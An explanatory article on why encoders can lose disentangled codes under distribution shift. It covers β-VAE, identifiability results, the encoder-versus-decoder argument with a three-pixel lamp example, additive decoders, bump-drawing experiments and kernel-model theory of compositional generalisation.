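# Why encoders can lose disentangled codes under distribution shift, and what transfer studies show

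## What is a disentangled code, and what can change in the inputs?

A disentangled code is a compact description of a piece of data, usually an image, in which each part represents one underlying property of what the image shows. One number might give an object's size, another its colour, and two more its position. Neural networks can learn to produce such codes from examples, and researchers hope that a network that represents colour and shape separately will also correctly encode combinations of the two that it never saw in training. But a network may separate the properties correctly in every training image and still give wrong codes once the inputs change.

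Researchers call the underlying properties of an image, such as shape and size, factors. Raw pixels count as entangled input because the factors are mixed across them, and no single pixel holds the shape or size of anything. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a code, and a decoder turns a code into an output, often another image. An autoencoder joins the two and trains them, without labels, to reproduce the encoder's input image. Because the code is much smaller than the image, training favours codes that keep what matters most for redrawing the image. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) call a code disentangled when single units change with single factors and stay more or less constant when the other factors vary.

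*Concepts, Properties and an Approach for Compositional Generalization* (Li, 2021) gives an example in which training includes a yellow moon and a red heart, and the test image is a yellow heart. The pattern is clearer in a slightly larger set, with three shapes in three colours on a black background, at any size and position, and three of the nine shape-colour pairings missing from training.

| | Red | Yellow | Blue |
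|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | seen | seen | unseen |
| Heart | seen | unseen | seen |
| Star | unseen | seen | seen |

Every shape and every colour occurs in training. A good code for the yellow heart would put "heart" in the same place as the red heart's code does, and "yellow" in the same place as the yellow moon's code does.

Scenes with several objects need more than one number per property. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) divides the code into slots, blocks of several numbers that each describe one object or concept. One slot might describe a penguin and another the desert behind it. The paper counts a code as correct if it recovers the true slots, even if they come in a different order or each describes its contents in its own units, as long as the order and units are the same for every image. For example, an encoder that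 represents yellow as 0.7 for moons and 0.4 for hearts has not recovered colour, because its units change with the shape.

### Why a yellow heart lies off the training manifold

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, or one point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. Most points in that space look like static. Pictures of red hearts on black form only a three-dimensional sheet within it, because three numbers (the heart's size and two coordinates) determine the whole picture. The data manifold is the surface that real inputs occupy within the space of all possible inputs. Here it consists of nine such sheets, one for each pairing of shape and colour. The support of a distribution is the region to which it gives non-zero probability, and the support of the training distribution covers only six of the nine sheets.

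The yellow heart's sheet lies apart from those six. If the image format stores red as light in the red channel alone, and yellow as light in both the red and green channels, a yellow heart has a heart-shaped patch of light in its green channel. No training picture has such a patch, because red and blue hearts leave the green channel dark and the yellow training pictures show only moons and stars. A yellow heart covering 1,000 pixels differs from a red heart in the same place by the channel's full range in 1,000 of the image's 12,288 numbers.

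The same picture is unremarkable when described by its factors, since both values are familiar. But the encoder's input is pixels, so Li expects trouble from a general-purpose encoder, meaning one whose architecture and training build in no knowledge of how the factors combine.

### Four ways for the inputs to change

Training data almost inevitably lacks some combinations of concept values. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, describe the possible inputs as a grid in which *k* concepts with *n* values each give *n*ᵏ cells. Ten concepts with ten values make ten billion combinations, though ten images are enough to show every value once. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, simulate these gaps by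 leaving part of the grid out of training. For instance, the training set has small hearts and large squares, and the test set has small squares and large hearts.

Their benchmark also includes tests where a single factor takes a value that was absent from training. For example, the training set may leave out some sizes in the middle of the range (interpolation) or all the large objects (extrapolation).

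Correlations between factors can change too, even if every value and every combination is present in training. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) give the example of foot length and body height, which are correlated in people. A network may encode both as one "size" number, which fails on a tall person with small feet. In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) work through a small case by hand. Two attributes have a correlation of 0.8 in training, and a linear model with full labels estimates each of them from noisy measurements. The best-fitting model uses the correlation to compensate for the noise, estimating each attribute as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other's. It explains 91.9% of the variance in training and 87.6% when the correlation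 disappears. A model that uses only each attribute's own measurement recovers the true relation and explains 90.9% in both cases. Ordinary training would still choose the first model, because it explains one percentage point more of the variance in the training data.

The last kind of change is in the domain, typically from synthetic images to real ones. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) provides a dataset well suited to testing this, with over a million images of physical objects that vary in seven factors, plus two simulated versions of the same set-up. A simulated and a real image can match exactly in these factors but differ in shadows, texture and camera noise. A domain change can also occur with other changes, so it helps to score them separately. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020) does this with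 one test on simulated images in colours new to the encoder and another on real images.

Compositional generalisation, in the strict sense, covers only unseen combinations of familiar values. Brady and colleagues define the out-of-domain set as every combination of slot values that each occur in training, minus the combinations that training covered. An object larger than any in training falls outside this definition because its size is new. A real photograph falls outside it because the process that turns factors into pixels has changed, whereas new combinations, new values and changed correlations leave that process fixed. A changed correlation usually falls outside as well, since it only makes familiar combinations more or less common. The boundary isn't sharp, however, because a strong enough correlation in the training data leaves the rare combinations unseen.

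The label also depends on how one divides the scene into components. If one slot holds an object's colour and shape together, the yellow heart is a new value of that slot and, by the strict definition, not a new combination. Li argues that the choice of components is partly subjective because it depends on how humans perceive the world, so a model needs some source for that choice.

### How researchers score a code

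Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, follow the usual procedure for codes learned without labels. They split the dataset so that the test images show only new combinations of factor values seen in training, train the encoder on the unlabelled training images, and freeze it. They then use a small number of labelled training images to fit a linear readout, a simple model that predicts each factor's true value from the code, and run the frozen encoder and the readout on the test images.

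For a quantity such as position, the readout is a regression scored by R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the factor's variance. A perfect readout scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For a category such as shape, the readout is a classifier scored by accuracy, and guessing at random among three shapes gives an accuracy of about one third.

The test is informative only if the readout is simple. Xu and colleagues observe that an "encoder" that merely copies the image could score well, given a powerful enough readout and enough labels. Uselis and colleagues similarly note that, by memorising, a high-capacity readout could make any encoder look compositional as long as the encoder gives different images different codes.

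A good linear score does not show that a code is disentangled. Suppose a code holds two numbers, the sum of an object's size and brightness and the difference between them. Changing the size changes both numbers, so the code is entangled, yet a linear readout recovers both factors perfectly. The linear score measures whether the information is present in an accessible form and whether that form stays the same out-of-domain.

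Disentanglement scores measure how well the parts of the code line up with the factors. In the version by Higgins and colleagues, the images in each pair share the value of one factor while the other factors vary. The parts of a disentangled code that carry the shared factor should differ least within each pair, and a linear classifier has to identify the factor from those differences. These scores are also flawed predictors of behaviour on new combinations of factors.

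### The β-VAE

Many of the experiments in this field use the β-VAE, the method that Higgins and colleagues introduced. It is a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a small bell curve for each part of the code, with a mean and a spread, in place of a single number. The decoder works from a random draw. Training maximises

E[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] − β · KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

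where *x* is the image, *z* the code and *q*(*z* | *x*) the encoder's bell curves. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, on how far those curves depart from a fixed target *p*(*z*), in which every part of the code is a standard bell curve independent of the rest. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Larger values make each departure more costly and so push the parts of the code towards independence.

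Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, interpret the penalty as a limit on information, because a part of the code whose curve always equals the target carries nothing about the image. They trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with β at 150 on pictures of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four parts of the code, while the β-VAE used two. In another experiment, they gave a decoder the true factors of simple shapes through a channel whose capacity they slowly raised. Position came through first, then size, then shape, and finally rotation.

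They hypothesize that factors tend to end up in separate parts because of this uneven value. Each factor is worth encoding at a different precision, and the encoder can only set precision part by part. But reconstructions get worse as β rises, and *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) notes that a strong enough penalty makes the model stop encoding the factor that matters least to the reconstruction.

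Pushing the parts of a code towards independence also relies on the factors being independent in the training data. In the moon-and-heart pictures they are not, because knowing that a shape is a heart rules out yellow. A model with separate, independent parts for colour and shape would give some probability to yellow hearts, so it would fit the training images less well than a model that mixes the two. Träuble and colleagues proved a general version of this for smoothly varying factors. If the target distribution has independent parts but the true factors are dependent, a model can match the data perfectly only with an entangled code.

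### Why images alone do not fix the factors

Even when the factors are independent, the images may not determine which code is disentangled. Suppose size and hue follow independent standard bell curves, so that a plot of one against the other is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves its shape unchanged, and the new coordinates, each a mixture of size and hue, are again independent bell curves. A second decoder that converts these mixtures back to size and hue before drawing the picture produces the same images with the same probabilities as the original. A code that is disentangled when size and hue are treated as the factors is therefore entangled when the two mixtures are, and vice versa.

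Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many transformations mix every factor into every coordinate and leave the distribution unchanged. The round cloud is the easiest case, but the theorem also holds for uniform distributions, which a rotation would change. More data does not help, because the original and mixed factors account for every image equally well.

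The theorem is about arbitrary ways of generating data, so real data may still have structure that a learner could exploit if its inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) fit the data. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs of this by training more than 12,000 models, using six unsupervised methods on seven datasets. They report in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the results. Random seeds and settings mattered more. Some runs produced good codes, but the team found no way to identify those runs without labels.

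Later work has mostly added information or assumptions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes auxiliary or conditioning information as a central way to restore identifiability. A model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine the true factors up to relabelling and rescaling.

In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) learn disentangled codes without labels. Their main requirement is that small changes in different factors move the image in perpendicular directions. This does not determine a single code, because a ball's position on a field can be described by two straight-line coordinates or by a distance and an angle, and both pairs meet the requirement. So they also require that all combinations of factor values can occur. On a rectangular field this favours the straight-line coordinates, because a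 distance that reaches a corner goes off the field at other angles. A training set without yellow hearts seems to conflict with this second requirement, at least if that requirement applies to the data and not just to what is possible in principle.

Schott and colleagues mention in passing a further limit that matters more for shifted inputs than the theorem does. Guarantees of this kind, at least for the weakly supervised methods they discuss, hold only for the training distribution and only with unlimited data. Even if an encoder provably had the right code for every picture in the six seen cells of the grid, the proof would not cover a yellow heart.

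## Why might an encoder fail on new combinations when a decoder does not?

In 2021 Li argued that a new combination, such as the yellow heart, affects the encoder and decoder differently. A decoder with the right structure should draw the picture correctly if it receives the right code, but the encoder may not produce that code. Li starts from a property that lets a model handle new combinations, then looks for it in the encoder and the decoder.

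### The conditional independence property

Li gives the example of a person holding something in each hand. An observer who can see only the left hand, which holds a fork, might guess that the right hand holds a knife or a spoon. Once the observer can see a spoon in the right hand, hiding the left hand would not change the observer's answer about the right.

To state this formally, suppose that the input has *k* components *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ, that the output has *k* components *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₖ, and that each output component corresponds to one input component. The conditional independence property is

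P(*Y*ᵢ | all the *X*s and all the other *Y*s) = P(*Y*ᵢ | *X*ᵢ)

for every *i*. Each output component depends on its own input component and on nothing else.

In training, every value of each *X*ᵢ occurs, and the model learns to give a high probability to the correct *Y*ᵢ. The test input is a combination of *X* values that never occurred together. The chain rule of probability, which holds for any model, splits the probability of the whole output into a product:

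P(*Y*₁, …, *Y*ₖ | *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ) = the product over *i* of P(*Y*ᵢ | *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ, *Y*₁, …, *Y*ᵢ₋₁)

If the model has the conditional independence property, everything except *X*ᵢ drops out of each term, which leaves

P(*Y*₁, …, *Y*ₖ | *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ) = P(*Y*₁ | *X*₁) × … × P(*Y*ₖ | *X*ₖ)

Training has already made the probability of each component high, so their product is high too, even when the combination is new. Suppose a model gives "heart" a probability of 0.95 when it has the evidence about shape, and "yellow" 0.95 when it has the evidence about colour. It then gives "yellow heart" about 0.90. The product shrinks as components are added, and would be about 0.60 for ten components at 0.95 each.

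The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends entirely on the property. A training set without yellow hearts does not constrain what a model outputs for one, and a model that treats a heart shape as evidence against yellow can fit the training set perfectly. So the property has to come from how the model works. It also requires an input that is already divided into separate components, which is not true of pixels.

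### What each half of the network receives

In Li's set-up, the decoder can reconstruct the input image, as in an autoencoder, or produce something else, such as a translation of an input sentence. It has a separate branch for each part of the code, and each component of the output depends on only one branch.

This wiring influences what the code learns. If only the colour part of the code can affect the colour of the output, the model cannot learn to get colours right unless that part carries colour. That part might carry shape as well, and Li thinks gradient descent, the standard training procedure, encourages this because it uses all available information, including redundant information. To counter this, Li adds random noise to the code and penalises large values. The penalty pulls the values together and the noise blurs nearby values, so the code keeps only the distinctions that the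 output needs.

Suppose the decoder receives the correct code for a yellow heart. Each part of that code has a value that appeared in training, so each branch of the decoder gets a familiar input. The encoder takes in all the pixels together, so its input can be unfamiliar even when each part of the code is not. Li writes that a general network "does not work well in such cases", and uses this difference by searching for a code from which a decoder reproduces the image.

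An encoder could also be built part by part, but the right structure is harder to impose on it than on a decoder. Li observes that people find it easier to describe how to produce an image than how to read one. Programmers can write a 3D game without machine learning, but computer vision is hard without it. Brady and colleagues have since proved a theorem about why the structure is harder to impose on an encoder. They also credit Kilbertus and colleagues with a related conjecture from 2018, that models usually generalise more easily from causes to effects than the reverse. Factors cause pixels, so under this conjecture a decoder works in the easier direction.

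### An example with three pixels

Picture two lamps above a row of three light sensors. Lamp 1 lights the left and middle sensors, lamp 2 lights the middle and right sensors, and the light adds up where the lamps overlap. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are 1 when the lamps are on and 0 when they are off, the three-pixel image is

*x* = *z*₁(1, 1, 0) + *z*₂(0, 1, 1)

The training images show both lamps off, only lamp 1 on, or only lamp 2 on. The held-out image shows both lamps on. Two different encoders can recover the lamps' states perfectly in training. A plain encoder reads the left pixel for lamp 1 and the right pixel for lamp 2. A gated encoder also reads the right pixel for lamp 2, but it encodes lamp 1 as on only if the left pixel is lit and the right pixel is dark.

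| Lamps (*z*₁, *z*₂) | Image | Plain encoder [*x*₁, *x*₃] | Gated encoder [*x*₁(1 − *x*₃), *x*₃] |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), seen | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0), seen | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1), seen | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1), unseen | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

For the held-out image, the gated encoder returns (0, 1), its code for lamp 2 alone. Each of the two pixels it reads was 1 in some training image, but they were never both 1 in the same one. The encoder has learned that lamp 1 is off whenever the right pixel is lit, which was true of every training image.

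Many other encoders fit the training images equally well. For any number *c*, replacing *x*₁(1 − *x*₃) with *x*₁(1 − *cx*₃) leaves the codes for those images unchanged, but gives 1 − *c* for lamp 1 on the held-out image. The training images therefore do not constrain that value. A penalty on the codes does not constrain it either, because all these encoders produce identical codes in training and so have the same penalty.

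An additive decoder does not have this freedom. Its output is *a*(*z*₁) + *b*(*z*₂), where *a* and *b* can be any functions that turn one lamp's state into a three-pixel image. Fitting the training images requires

- *a*(0) + *b*(0) = (0, 0, 0)
- *a*(1) + *b*(0) = (1, 1, 0)
- *a*(0) + *b*(1) = (0, 1, 1)

Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives *a*(1) + *b*(1) = (1, 2, 1), which is the held-out image. The functions *a* and *b* can still vary, because adding a constant image to *a* and subtracting it from *b* leaves every sum the same, but the output for the new combination is fixed. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result of this kind for factors that vary smoothly. In one of its illustrations, the training images never show two balls high up at the same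 time, but an additive decoder can still draw that scene.

The decoder succeeds because its structure is additive. Adding a term *z*₁*z*₂*v* to its output, where *v* is any three-pixel image, leaves the training images unchanged but shifts the held-out one by *v*. A decoder that can include such terms has the same problem as the encoder. In experiments reported in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025), ordinary networks given the correct coordinates of a bump to draw still largely failed on held-out pairs of coordinates, often drawing several bumps.

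### Does training find the bad encoder?

The three-pixel example proves that an encoder can be perfect in training and wrong on a new combination, but not that training will produce such an encoder. Li's 2021 paper asserts this second claim without proving it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) states it explicitly as an assumption: a model can generalise to new combinations only if each of its components receives inputs that it met in training. Li's reason is that a network has limited capacity and compresses its input as early as it can, so it tends to treat an unfamiliar input as a familiar one. The gated encoder's mistake fits this description, since it gives two lit lamps the code of one. Li also allows exceptions.

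Linear encoders are an exception. A linear encoder computes each part of the code as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The held-out image equals the image of lamp 1 plus the image of lamp 2 minus the blank image, so any linear encoder that fits the training images must give it the correct code, (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1). This includes [*x*₂ − *x*₃, *x*₃], which uses the middle pixel even though that pixel's value in the held-out image, 2, never occurred in training.

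The linear encoder's success on the held-out image depends on the light from the lamps adding up. Suppose the sensors saturate at 1, so that two lit lamps give (1, 1, 1). The encoder [*x*₂ − *x*₃, *x*₃] still fits the training images, but now returns (0, 1) for the held-out one. The additive decoder is wrong too, because it still produces (1, 2, 1). Addition also fails in pictures when one object hides another. *COAT Measuring Object Compositionality in Emergent Representations* illustrates this by adding and subtracting the pixels of familiar scenes, which gives almost exactly the new scene when there is little occlusion but a visibly wrong result when occlusion is strong.

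For more flexible networks, the outcome depends on which of the many perfect fits training finds. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies this for functions of two-valued inputs, with part of the input space missing from training. It proves for some simple models, and observes in experiments with Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, that networks tend to learn the fit of lowest degree, roughly the one that multiplies the fewest inputs together. This tendency would favour the plain encoder, *x*₁, which has degree 1, over *x*₁(1 − *x*₃), which has degree 2.

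A preference for low-degree rules helps only if the true rule is the lowest-degree rule that fits the training data. Abbe and colleagues give an example of a majority vote among three voters, where +1 is yes and −1 is no, and the first two never both vote no in training. The true rule, (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃)/2, has degree 3, but a degree-2 rule, (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₃ − *x*₂*x*₃)/2, fits the same data. If the first two voters vote no and the third votes yes, the degree-2 rule returns +1, although the majority voted no.

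The preference for low-degree fits is also less reliable when inputs can take more than two values, as pixels do. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) gives a case where the correct output is always 1 and one input, *x*₁, is always 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit is the constant 1, but a network with fixed random features and a trained output layer can converge to (2/5)*x*₁ + 3/5, which equals 1 in training but 0.6 when *x*₁ is 0. In the paper's experiments, Transformers sometimes learned the lowest-degree fit and sometimes a higher-degree one.

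In a small experiment in Li's 2025 paper, networks were trained to output 1 if an odd number of three input bits are 1. Training covered six of the eight possible strings and left out 100 and 110. A fully connected network that took all three bits together scored 0% on those two strings over five runs. A network that first combined the first two bits, and then combined the result with the third, scored 100%. With this structure, each step receives only pairs of values that occur in training. Without a penalty similar to the one in Li's 2021 design, the structured network also scored 0%.

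The score is 0%, worse than guessing, because changing one bit always changes the answer. Every training string that differs from 100 or 110 in a single bit therefore has the opposite answer, and a network that answers as it did for the most similar training strings gets both wrong. This makes the task unusually hard for a general network, so the result is weak evidence of how often the same failure happens with images, where similar inputs tend to have similar codes.

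*Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics* (Ren and Sutherland) shows that compositional mappings are the simplest one-to-one mappings, meaning they have the shortest description, and that gradient descent usually favours simple mappings. This would explain why some networks generalise to new combinations without help. However, the simplest mapping for the complete set of combinations need not be the simplest one that fits an incomplete set, as the voting example shows.

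By contrast, *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* analyses deep linear networks and finds that, on every dataset in the family it considers, networks without separate modules do not learn the systematic mapping even though it is available to them. So linearity alone does not protect a network on every kind of data. *The Spurious Composition Problem*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, comes closest to Li's terms. They measure how much the representation of one component reveals about the components that occurred with it, and prove that a model generalises to new combinations if and only if this leakage is small, up to constants. They also prove that ordinary training, which minimises only average training error, causes leakage on any "realistic" compositional training set, though a training set of three images of two lamps may not be realistic in their sense.

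Experiments on images show the failure, although its size varies widely. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) formalise Li's contrast. They prove that an additive decoder generalises to new combinations if the code is correct in training and each pixel depends on at most one object, and they note that nothing in ordinary autoencoder training makes the encoder do the same. They trained an autoencoder with an additive decoder on pictures of two shapes that never overlap, using only a narrow strip of the possible combinations. The codes predicted the objects' true properties with an R² of 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on new ones.

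Brady and colleagues found a much larger drop with photorealistic renderings of animals. Encoders trained from scratch were almost always right on familiar combinations, but their accuracy fell below 8% on new pairings of animal and background. When the new combinations were pairs of animals that never overlapped, accuracy stayed above 95%. They suggest that the encoder's task is simpler when each pixel depends on only one object, which matches the role of overlap in the lamp example. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, because a small position error lowers R², while a small error in the code may not change which animal a classifier picks.

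### Language as a possible exception

Li suggests that the encoder's problem may be less severe for language. Most sentences in a news article are new to its readers, yet people can often read simple sentences at a constant speed. A word usually keeps its spelling, part of speech and meaning from one sentence to the next, which is why a general-purpose dictionary is possible. A network could therefore find the words in a new sentence the same way it did in old ones, and look up the same information for each word. In the lamp example, this would be like giving each lamp its own sensor.

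Li limits the suggestion to some language tasks, and it covers only part of those tasks because they involve more than finding the words. *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization* (2021) attributes part of the failure on new sentences to the network's internal representations, where the representation of a word can mix with its context. The paper trains a Transformer on sentences with up to four nested prepositional phrases, tests it on sentences with five, and compares the internal codes behind the outputs "in", "on" and "beside". If these codes were perfectly disentangled, the code for "in" would be the same in every context.

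Karuturi and colleagues also tested their theory on language benchmarks. A training method that penalises leakage between components raised accuracy on new combinations by 30 to 46 percentage points over the strongest alternative. The other methods were therefore still failing on many new combinations, even though text already comes divided into words.

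## If the code is correct, does the rest of the model generalise?

Li expects a decoder with the right structure to succeed once it has the right code, but most networks that use a code lack that structure. Researchers can test these networks by removing the encoder and feeding the true factors to the rest of the model.

### Drawing a bump at given coordinates

Liang, Qian and colleagues ran this test in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. Their networks receive two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and must draw a Gaussian bump, a small blurred spot, at that position in a blank *N* by *N* pixel greyscale image. The training positions form a square ring around a missing block, or in other runs leave out a block in a corner. Every value of *x* and *y* still occurs in training, so a bump in the missing block is a new combination of familiar values.

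The code is disentangled by construction, because separate input units carry *x* and *y*. The team tried four ways of writing the coordinates:

- one-hot, with *N* units for *x* and *N* for *y*, and a single unit switched on in each group
- local bump, with the same 2*N* units, but with the neighbours of the chosen unit partly on
- positional, another code that spreads each coordinate over a group of units
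- ramp, with only two units, whose activity rises with *x* and with *y*

The networks had low squared error on the ring and high error in the missing block with all four encodings. With some encodings, they had a little success near the block's edges, where a new bump overlaps familiar ones. Convolutional and fully connected networks, with roughly 300,000 parameters each, gave similar results.

If the network has never seen column 14 together with row 14, it tends to wrongly draw several bumps when asked for that position, some in column 14 at familiar rows and others in row 14 at familiar columns. Liang and colleagues found that such an image is close to the sum of two outputs, one for the requested *x* with an average of the training *y* inputs, and one for the requested *y* with an average of the training *x* inputs. The network responds as if a training image were relevant when it matches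 the request in either *x* or *y*, although the task requires a match in both. So it does use the two coordinates separately, but it does so to retrieve and overlay memorised images.

The same thing happened with a single factor. A network was trained to draw a handwritten "4" at every angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it produced a blend of the images at the two edges of the gap.

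To see where the separation of *x* and *y* disappears, the team measured how each layer's activity changes when *x* or *y* changes slightly. Their factorisation score is

1 − |*g*ₓᵧ| / (|*g*ₓₓ| + |*g*ᵧᵧ|)

where *g*ₓₓ and *g*ᵧᵧ are the squared sizes of the two changes and *g*ₓᵧ is their inner product. The score is 1 if the changes are perpendicular and ½ if they are identical. It fell gradually with depth, as did the accuracy of linear readouts of *x* and *y*. The team's explanation is that the coordinates fill a complete square, while the training images have a hole in the middle. Layers that fit those images have to bend the square, and the bending mixes the factors again.

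These scores do not prove that mixing causes the failure. Any network that draws the bump has to mix *x* and *y* eventually, because the brightness of each pixel depends on both. The repairs are better evidence, because the failure goes away when they change how the mixing happens.

### Two repairs

One repair changes the architecture so that each value of *x* and each value of *y* has its own learned *N*-by-*N* picture, and later layers combine the two pictures for a given input. Without further constraints, this architecture had the lowest error on the trained positions but the highest on the missing ones.

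Liang and colleagues then added two penalties. An entropy penalty pushes each picture towards low rank, so that it can be built from a few row and column patterns. A variance penalty discourages those patterns from varying along their length. Used alone, the entropy penalty helped only marginally, while the variance penalty helped much more but raised the error on trained positions. Together they gave the lowest error in the missing block and kept the error on trained positions low. The learned picture for "*x* = 14" then looked like a stripe at that position.

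The other repair supplies the stripes as training data, in 2*N* images that each show one coordinate alone, with the other input set to −1. A network trained only on stripes drew both stripes at once for a new pair of coordinates, forming a plus sign. When the training set also included some bumps from outside the missing block, the network drew proper bumps inside the block. Neurons in its early layers responded in stripes, and later layers narrowed these responses to the place where the stripes cross.

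To place bumps correctly 90% of the time, networks trained only on bumps needed a number of examples that grew roughly as *N*³, while networks trained on both stripes and bumps needed a number that grew in proportion to *N*. The mixed training set had about 2*N* stripes and 7*N* bumps, or 56 and 196 for an image 28 pixels wide.

Both repairs make the network draw each factor separately in the output space before combining them. This works well for positions, but it is less clear what a picture of "yellow" without any shape would be, and Liang and colleagues do not claim that their method applies to every kind of factor. A follow-up, *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026), confirms the failure on a similar coordinate-to-image task, where the ratio of out-of-domain to in-domain error rose as convolutional decoders got deeper. A decoder with the correct factorisation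 built in by hand behaved more predictably but reconstructed images less well. The paper's own architecture kept the error low everywhere.

### Which tasks a fixed code can support

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) offers a theory of kernel models that explains much of this. Kernel models apply a fixed transformation to the code and then train a linear readout. The model's output for a new input depends only on how similar that input is to each training input. Neural networks behave approximately like this if they are very wide or start with large weights.

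The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red heart is as similar to a red moon as it is to a yellow heart. One-hot codes for each component have this property, and a very wide network with random weights preserves it.

Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that such a model can only add up values, one for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred in training. With two components, its output is

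*f*(*z*₁, *z*₂) = *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) + *f*₁₂(*z*₁, *z*₂)

The last term lets the model fit any training set. For a pair that never occurred in training, that term is absent and only the sum of the first two remains. The model can therefore generalise only on tasks whose answers have this additive form.

| Task | What the model has to do | Solvable in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add the hidden values of two items | Yes |
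| Ordering | Infer A > C from A > B and B > C | Yes |
| Context dependence | Use a cue to decide which of two features gives the answer | Yes, if the cue has occurred with each value of both features |
| Equivalence | Infer A = C from A = B and B = C | No |
| Multiplication | Multiply the hidden values of two items | No |

The model fails to generalise on equivalence. Suppose A and C belong to one class and D and F to another, and none of the pairs below occurred in training. The model needs high values for *f*₁(A) + *f*₂(C) and *f*₁(D) + *f*₂(F), and low values for *f*₁(A) + *f*₂(F) and *f*₁(D) + *f*₂(C). This is impossible because the two sums that should be high contain the same four terms as the two that should be low, so both pairs have the same total.

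Drawing a bump is a multiplication task, because the brightness of a pixel is a function of *x* times a function of *y*. A 3-by-3 image with a one-pixel bump is small enough to solve exactly. Let the training set contain every position except the centre, and let the similarity of two positions be 3 if they are identical, 1 if they share a row or a column, and 0 otherwise. When the input asks for the centre, the kernel model with the smallest readout weights produces this image:

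| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −0.13 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| −0.13 | 0.31 | −0.13 |

The centre stays dark because that pixel was dark in every training image. The four pixels that share its row or column light up. Liang and colleagues trained ordinary networks rather than kernel models and used bumps wider than one pixel, but their networks made mistakes of the same form.

### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

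A kernel model can also fail on tasks that it could solve in principle. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways in which this happens.

The first, memorisation leak, appears in addition tasks. Suppose that each item stands for a whole number from −4 to 4 and that training contains only pairs in which at least one item is 0. The model is trained on sums such as 3 + 0 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4, then tested on 3 + 4. A model that gave each item its own value and added the two values would get 7.

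However, the model also has a feature for each whole pair, and training spreads the weight over all the features that help. Suppose each single item accounts for 0.4 of the representation's strength and the pair for the remaining 0.2. In "3 + 0 = 3", training splits the credit 2 to 1 between the item "3" and the pair "3 with 0", giving them values of 2 and 1. In the same way, the item "4" gets about 2.67. The pair "3 with 4" is new and adds nothing, so the model answers 2 + 2.67, or about 4.67.

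The general formula says that every answer on new pairs shrinks by the same factor,

*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*)

where *S* is the strength of a single item and *p* is the number of values that training pairs with everything. For *S* = 0.4 and *p* = 1 this gives two thirds. If training also includes every pair containing −1 or 1, *p* rises to 3 and the answer to 3 + 4 improves to exactly 6. The leak disappears only when *S* reaches ½, where the pair has no feature of its own. Depth works against this: Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that in random networks with the common ReLU activation, the whole combination takes over the representation as the number of layers grows. An extremely deep network of this kind is a look-up table, even if its input is perfectly disentangled.

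Shortcut bias comes from an uneven training set. In the context task, a cue determines which of two features gives the answer, P or Q. Suppose training leaves out every input where feature 1 indicates Q and feature 2 indicates P. The remaining inputs indicate PP, PQ or QQ, in equal numbers. When the cue selects feature 1, the answer is P two times out of three, and when it selects feature 2, the answer is Q two times out of three. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training set right from the cue alone and memorise the rest. On the inputs left out of training, this shortcut always gives the wrong answer. Kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on these inputs, depending on the depth and activation function of the network that supplied the representation. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity could explain why studies disagree about whether disentangled codes are useful.

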